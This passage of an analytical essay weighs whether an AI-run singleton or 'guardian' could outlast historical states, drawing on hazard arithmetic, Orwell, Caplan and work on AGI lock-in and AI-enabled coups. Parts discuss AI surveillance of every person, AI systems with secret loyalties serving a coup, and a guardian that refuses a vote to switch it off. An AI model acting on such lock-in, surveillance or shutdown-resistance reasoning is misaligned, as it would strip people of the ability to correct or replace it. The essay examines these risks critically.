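The ceiling applies only if the hazard is constant. More generally, for at least a 50% chance of lasting 10,000 years, the yearly hazards over that period must add up to no more than about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. A hazard that starts high can meet this condition if it falls quickly enough.

| Internal hazard without rivals | Sum over 10,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
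|---|---|---|
| 0.2% a year, constant | 20 | 2 in a billion |
| 0.2% at first, halving every 1,000 years | 2.9 | 6% |
| 0.2% at first, halving every 200 years | 0.58 | 56% |

Even odds require the hazard to halve about every 240 years. If conquest still made up 60% of the hazard, a total hazard that started at 0.5% would have to halve about every 96 years. Removing conquest helps in this case, but how fast the hazard declines matters more.

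The mean life is a poor guide to how long a typical state lasts when the hazard falls with age. Suppose the hazard at age *t* is 1/(500 + *t*) a year, which starts at 0.2% and halves by age 500. The mean life is then infinite because a few states last enormously long, yet only about 5% reach 10,000 years.

A falling hazard in a group of states may also result from frailty, as the weaker states disappear and leave the sturdier ones. The longer a state of unknown type survives, the more likely it is to be one of the sturdy ones. But the hazard can never fall below that of the sturdiest type. In the frailty example this is 0.05% a year, and only about 0.3% of states would last 10,000 years without conquest. For the odds of lasting that long to be even, many states would need to have almost no internal hazard, or each state's hazard would need to keep falling as it aged.

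Scheffer and colleagues found that the hazard for premodern states rose over the first two centuries, although some modern dictators become safer the longer they rule. The early loss of weak states should have pulled the average hazard down, so each state's own hazard must have risen more steeply than the average did. If a singleton aged in the same way, its internal hazard would have to start well below 0.007% a year to give it even odds of lasting 10,000 years.

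## Would a singleton outlast the states of the past?

Removing conquest might make a singleton last a few times longer than past states, but it could last for tens of thousands of years only if its risk of internal breakdown were also extremely low. Writers on totalitarianism and advanced AI have suggested several ways this might happen, including total surveillance, rulers who never age and officials who cannot be disloyal. Nobody has tried most of these, so history is a better guide to the dangers they would have to remove than to whether they would work.

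### Rulers with nothing outside to fear

In George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), a banned book explains how the Party stays in power in Oceania, one of three superstates that divide the world. It lists four ways for a ruling group to fall: an outside power conquers it, it governs so badly that the masses revolt, a strong and discontented middle group forms below it, or it loses its confidence and will to govern. According to the book, all four are usually present to some degree, and a ruling class able to guard against all of them would stay in power permanently.

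In George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, the Party no longer fears conquest, because none of the superstates is strong enough to conquer another. It does not fear revolt either, since people with no standard of comparison never realise they are oppressed. The remaining dangers are ambitious people just below the top and doubt among the rulers, and the Party uses surveillance and indoctrination against both. Its leader, Big Brother, may not be a real person, so he need never die and leave a succession crisis.

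Oceania is not a singleton, though, and its stability depends partly on its rivals. In Orwell's account, the superstates fight a permanent war that keeps their populations afraid and helps all three states survive. He also thought that the danger of defeat had once kept rulers in touch with reality. They could claim in politics or religion that two and two made five, but if they designed guns on that basis, they would lose the war. Like Hanson's argument about decaying institutions, this applies to a guardian as well as to a tyranny. If a guardian misunderstood what people needed, no competitor would expose the mistake.

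The economist Bryan Caplan considered the same problem in "The Totalitarian Threat", a chapter of the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. In extracts on Econlib (2005), he asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by accident. Nazi Germany lost a war after less than 13 years, while the Soviet Union and China became much less brutal after Stalin and Mao died. Caplan concludes that succession is the key to how long such regimes last. A totalitarian state must let its future leaders learn about freer countries or it will fall behind those countries, but what the leaders learn weakens their belief in the system. A totalitarian world government would not face this dilemma. The legal scholar Ilya Somin similarly argues in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017) that a world government would have no competitors and no freer neighbours to serve as an example.

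Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and then last at least another 1,000, according to Econlib (2008). If the chance of it emerging is 20%, the chance of it then lasting 1,000 years is 25%, which implies a constant hazard of about 0.14% a year. If the chance of it emerging is 10%, the chance of it lasting is 50% and the hazard is about 0.07% a year. Both hazards are at least ten times the 0.007% that would give even odds of lasting 10,000 years, so Caplan's worry does not require a nearly permanent regime.

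Caplan's evidence comes from only a few regimes, and his own comments on Orwell suggest another weakness in his argument. In a 2021 commentary for Econlib, he writes that the Soviet Union would still exist if Mikhail Gorbachev had been a confident Stalinist, since the regime survived the famines of the 1930s and collapsed when conditions were, by Soviet standards, excellent. But he also thinks that Orwell overlooked power struggles within the ruling party, and that these would have been enough to make Oceania unstable. Svolik's figures support Caplan on this point, since insiders removed about two-thirds of the dictators Svolik counted. A world government run by people would have the same struggles.

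### How AI could preserve an institution

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make a detailed case for much greater stability. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, here meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution run by AGI and gave it the means to defend itself, the institution could pursue its goals for at least millions of years. They claim only that this is feasible, and do not estimate how likely anyone is to do it.

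The institution would first have to store its goals without losing any detail. It could keep them as whole artificial minds and ask those minds how the goals apply to a new situation. Copies in many places would protect the minds against accidents, and digital error correction would repair small faults.

Several copies could also vote on difficult decisions. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of judging a case wrongly. If their errors are independent, a majority of three will be wrong about 0.03% of the time and a majority of five about 0.001%. But if a flaw in their shared design causes all of them to err in 0.1% of cases, adding copies cannot bring the error rate below 0.1%. Copying therefore protects much better against random damage than against a mistake that was there from the start.

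Keeping the goals unchanged is harder, because an AI that acts in the world has to keep learning, and what it learns might change its goals. Finnveden and colleagues suggest restarting an unaltered copy for important decisions, resetting other copies often, and having copies that have learned less supervise those that have learned more. If some argument kept changing the copies' goals, the institution could avoid exposing them to it or, in the extreme case, stop all philosophical and technological progress. They think an institution could more likely than not eliminate internal drift in these ways, but admit that they cannot rule out every source of it. A guardian that stopped all such progress would be less able to protect people, since it would have to understand new dangers to guard against them.

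Finally, the institution would have to survive attacks and disasters. Toby Ord estimates that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance per century of causing human extinction or permanent collapse. At that rate, the risk over 10,000 years is only about 1%, and machines with their own power supply could survive disasters that people could not.

To deal with human opponents, the institution could in principle replace the whole population with loyal AI systems, but Finnveden and colleagues consider this far more than stability would require. A less extreme option is to have one AI watch each person. In 2022, renting chips with roughly the computing speed of a human brain cost about $10 an hour. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would cost about $700 trillion a year, some seven times the output of the world economy. But the price of computing has historically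 fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and even at the slower rate, the annual cost would drop to about $19 trillion after 20 years. Finnveden and colleagues think much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction or a competing power, or from escaping into space.

An institution would not need all this at first. It could make itself stable for a few decades, then use that time to make itself stable for centuries. This may be the best reason to expect a singleton to do better than past states, because its hazard would fall with age, while that of premodern states rose. To have even odds of lasting 10,000 years, the invented state would have to halve its hazard about every 240 years. That seems possible for an institution that could test and improve its own staff, but there is no example of one that has done so.

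Forethought's more recent *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* argues that such stability could come soon. It puts the chance of an intelligence explosion, a very rapid increase in AI capabilities, starting within ten years at more than one in three. Many new ways of making institutions and values last could then appear in quick succession. If so, whoever held power then might have an unusually large influence on what followed, and there would be little time to correct a badly designed singleton.

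### Doubts about permanent dictatorship

Stuart Armstrong, an AI risk researcher, thinks novels have made permanent dictatorship seem more plausible than it is. In *Orwell and fictional evidence for dictatorship stability*, he points out that the most durable governments have been monarchies and democracies. Harsh regimes have also often softened without a revolution. Robespierre's own colleagues deposed him before the Terror had lasted a year, the worst of Stalinism ended with Stalin, and Britain's rulers gradually gave more people the vote.

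A reader replied that this is partly a selection effect. Anyone who picks out history's most brutal rulers will find that their successors were milder, just as the children of very tall parents are usually shorter than their parents. The objection is fair, and regimes can also get worse, as the Soviet one did in the 1930s. Armstrong himself says that advanced surveillance, or the lack of any better-governed neighbour, could make a future dictatorship last longer. His examples still show that a ruling group can change course while it keeps power. This gives people living under a tyranny a reason for hope, but it also means that a guardian might stop protecting people while it stays in power.

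Orwell did not expect tyranny to last forever either. In a 1946 essay on the political writer James Burnham, quoted on Econlib, he predicted that a slave empire would not endure because "slavery is no longer a stable basis for human society". He did not explain why this would hold for a state with perfect surveillance. He was more careful in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where he considered what the rulers would have to prevent to stay in power.

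The political scientist Alexander Wendt argued in 2003 that a world state is inevitable, probably within about 200 years, because people and groups want others to recognise them as equals with rights. Jebari and Adler (2025) write in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* that he thinks unequal recognition is possible but unstable, because the side that lacks recognition keeps struggling for it and suppressing that struggle takes resources. Even the stronger side is dissatisfied, because respect from people it regards as inferior means little to it.

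It follows that a world state would have more internal disorder if it had conquered its provinces than if they had joined as equals. The revolt against Qin fits this well, but Chinese dynasties ruled very unequal societies for centuries. Wendt's argument also concerns what people want more than whether they could win. An AI guardian might not care whether people respected it, and could suppress them for much longer than a human government could. It could also give people equal rights with one another, but it could hardly make them its equals.

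### The old causes and their counterparts

#### Conquest

By definition, no outside power on Earth can conquer a singleton. Finnveden and colleagues consider an alien civilisation the most serious exception, but they don't expect humanity to meet one for billions of years. A rival that formed inside the singleton could conquer it much sooner, so the risk of conquest depends on the risk of secession.

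#### Succession

An AI would not grow old, which removes the most predictable crisis a dictatorship faces, but this may help less than it seems to. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg which found that the average dictator would hold power only about four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because other people remove so many dictators before they die of old age.

An AI guardian would have successors too, because somebody, or the guardian itself, would want to replace it with a better version. Suppose each update has a one in 1,000 chance of changing its goals without anyone noticing. With one update a year, the chance that the original goals last 10,000 years is about one in 22,000. With one update a century, it is about 90%. Less frequent updates would make the goals more likely to last, but would also leave the guardian with outdated abilities for longer.

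#### Coups

Insiders are the greatest danger to human rulers, and AI could reduce this danger or make it much worse. A coup normally needs soldiers and officials who will join it or at least not resist. If loyal AI systems did their work, a plotter could not win over those systems with promises of money or office. But a plotter who could change the systems' loyalties would no longer need many allies. If ten people each independently have an even chance of agreeing to join a plot, the chance that all ten agree is about one in 1,000, compared with one in two if the plot needs only one particular person.

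Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar discuss this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They worry about AI systems that are openly loyal to a single leader, systems with secret loyalties built in during development, and a small group having sole access to the most capable systems. Any of these could help a few people take over a state. A guardian would be an even more valuable target, because whoever controlled it would control the world.

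One defence is to require several separate authorities to agree before important actions are taken. Jebari and Adler describe a plan by the political scientist Daniel Deudney to place nuclear weapons under a worldwide institution that cannot use them unless its separate parts agree. A similar rule for a guardian would make it harder for one person to change its goals, but it would also slow the guardian down in an emergency, and the separate authorities could become factions.

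#### Revolts

Finnveden and colleagues divide rebellions into those in which the regime's own supporters join or stand aside, and those that succeed despite its supporters' resistance. Loyal machines would eliminate the first kind, and overwhelming military strength would make the second very unlikely. Past revolts suggest that these advantages would make a regime much harder to overthrow. Most of China's hundreds of revolts failed, and the Russian monarchy fell in 1917 after the soldiers in its capital refused to fire on the crowds and joined them.

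A benevolent guardian could still face a peaceful revolt. People who had lived in safety for centuries might decide they no longer needed protection and vote to switch the guardian off. It would then end without anyone defeating it, unless it refused, which would bring it much closer to the tyrannies Caplan fears.

#### Secession

A region could break away if it had its own weapons and computers, and a colony around another star would be hard to supervise because messages would take years to arrive. Finnveden and colleagues think distant colonies could keep the same goals if each began with an exact copy and they had agreed in advance on how to settle disputes. This would prevent the disloyalty that past states faced from their governors, but only if the copies' goals did not diverge, since governors with different goals would be the singleton's most capable rivals.

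A second AI could be just as dangerous, even without any territory. A singleton might prefer an older, slower kind of AI whose goals are more stable, but it would then have to stop everyone else from building a better one. That would be difficult for even a few decades, and the singleton would have to do it for as long as it lasted.

| | Counterpart for an AI guardian | Supported by evidence | Still an assumption |
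|---|---|---|---|
| Conquest | None, unless a rival forms inside or arrives from space | Break-ups have often created new rivals | Nobody can get beyond the guardian's reach |
| Succession | Updating or replacing the AI | New rulers often change policy, and handovers sometimes end regimes | Updates can leave its goals unchanged |
| Coup | Someone with access takes control or alters its goals | Insiders remove most dictators | Nobody can corrupt its AI staff |
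| Revolt | People attack it or vote to switch it off | Most revolts fail, especially when the army stays loyal | Machines would stay loyal indefinitely |
| Secession | A region, a colony, a copy or a second AI becomes independent | Provinces with their own forces have broken away | Copies would not drift apart, and nobody could build a second AI in secret |

The evidence shows which dangers are real for governments run by people, but nearly all the reasons to expect an AI guardian to escape those dangers are assumptions about technology that does not exist yet. The assumptions are also related, because the guardian's staff, updates and copies might all fail together if someone found a way to alter its goals.

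### When protection ends

A state can fail without its people losing everything it provided. The princes of Rajasthan kept their thrones under British protection, and many Roman landowners in Gaul kept their estates under Gothic kings. Conquest was sometimes far worse, as for the Illinois Confederation, whose population almost disappeared. But even then other societies survived, and when a state collapsed without a conqueror, its people could often flee to a neighbour.

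If a singleton failed, nobody outside it could take in its people or take over its work. Jebari and Adler argue that a world system of governance would lower the risk of extinction by preventing wars between great powers, ending arms races and helping countries cooperate against pandemics and other shared dangers. If a singleton provided all of this and then failed, people would lose it all at once. Groups competing to replace it would also have reason to build weapons quickly and neglect safety. The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme accidentally released anthrax in 1979, during an arms race between two powers that never fought each other directly.

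The harm from a failure depends heavily on how long people go without protection. Ord put the risk of human extinction or irreversible collapse in this century at about one in six. If the risk without a guardian were always that high, a gap of four years, like the one between the Qin and Han dynasties, would carry a risk of about 0.7%. The median gap in Levine and Modica's list, 100 years, would carry a risk of 17%, and the longest, 369 years, a risk of 49%. Ord did not mean his estimate to apply to every century, and the first years after a guardian failed could be much more dangerous than the average.

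The next table extends this example over 10,000 years. It assumes that the guardian removes all risk of extinction or collapse while it works, that its hazard is constant, and that an equally good guardian replaces it after each gap.

| Guardian's mean life | Gap after each failure | Chance that humanity avoids catastrophe for 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| No guardian | – | about 1 in 80 million |
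| 2,000 years | 100 years | 45% |
| 2,000 years | 4 years | 96% |
| 20,000 years | 100 years | 92% |

Shortening the gap from 100 years to four helps slightly more than making the guardian last ten times as long. Historians who want to learn from past states should therefore study how quickly order returned as well as how long it lasted. Human extinction would leave nobody to restore order. According to Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, if humans died out and most other mammals survived, another species would more likely than not eventually develop a technological civilisation, but this could take hundreds of millions of years.

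If someone changed a guardian's goals, it would have failed even if it kept its name, computers and territory. The methods that Finnveden and colleagues propose would then protect the new goals as well as they were meant to protect the old ones. A corrupted guardian might permanently prevent people from building a replacement, which they could at least try to do after a state failed. Letting some outside body correct or replace the guardian could therefore be safer, although it would also make the guardian easier to overthrow.

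A second guardian kept in reserve would shorten the gap after a failure, and it could have a different design so that a single flaw would not disable both. But whoever could switch it on would have the means to challenge the first, and the singleton would then have a rival of similar power.
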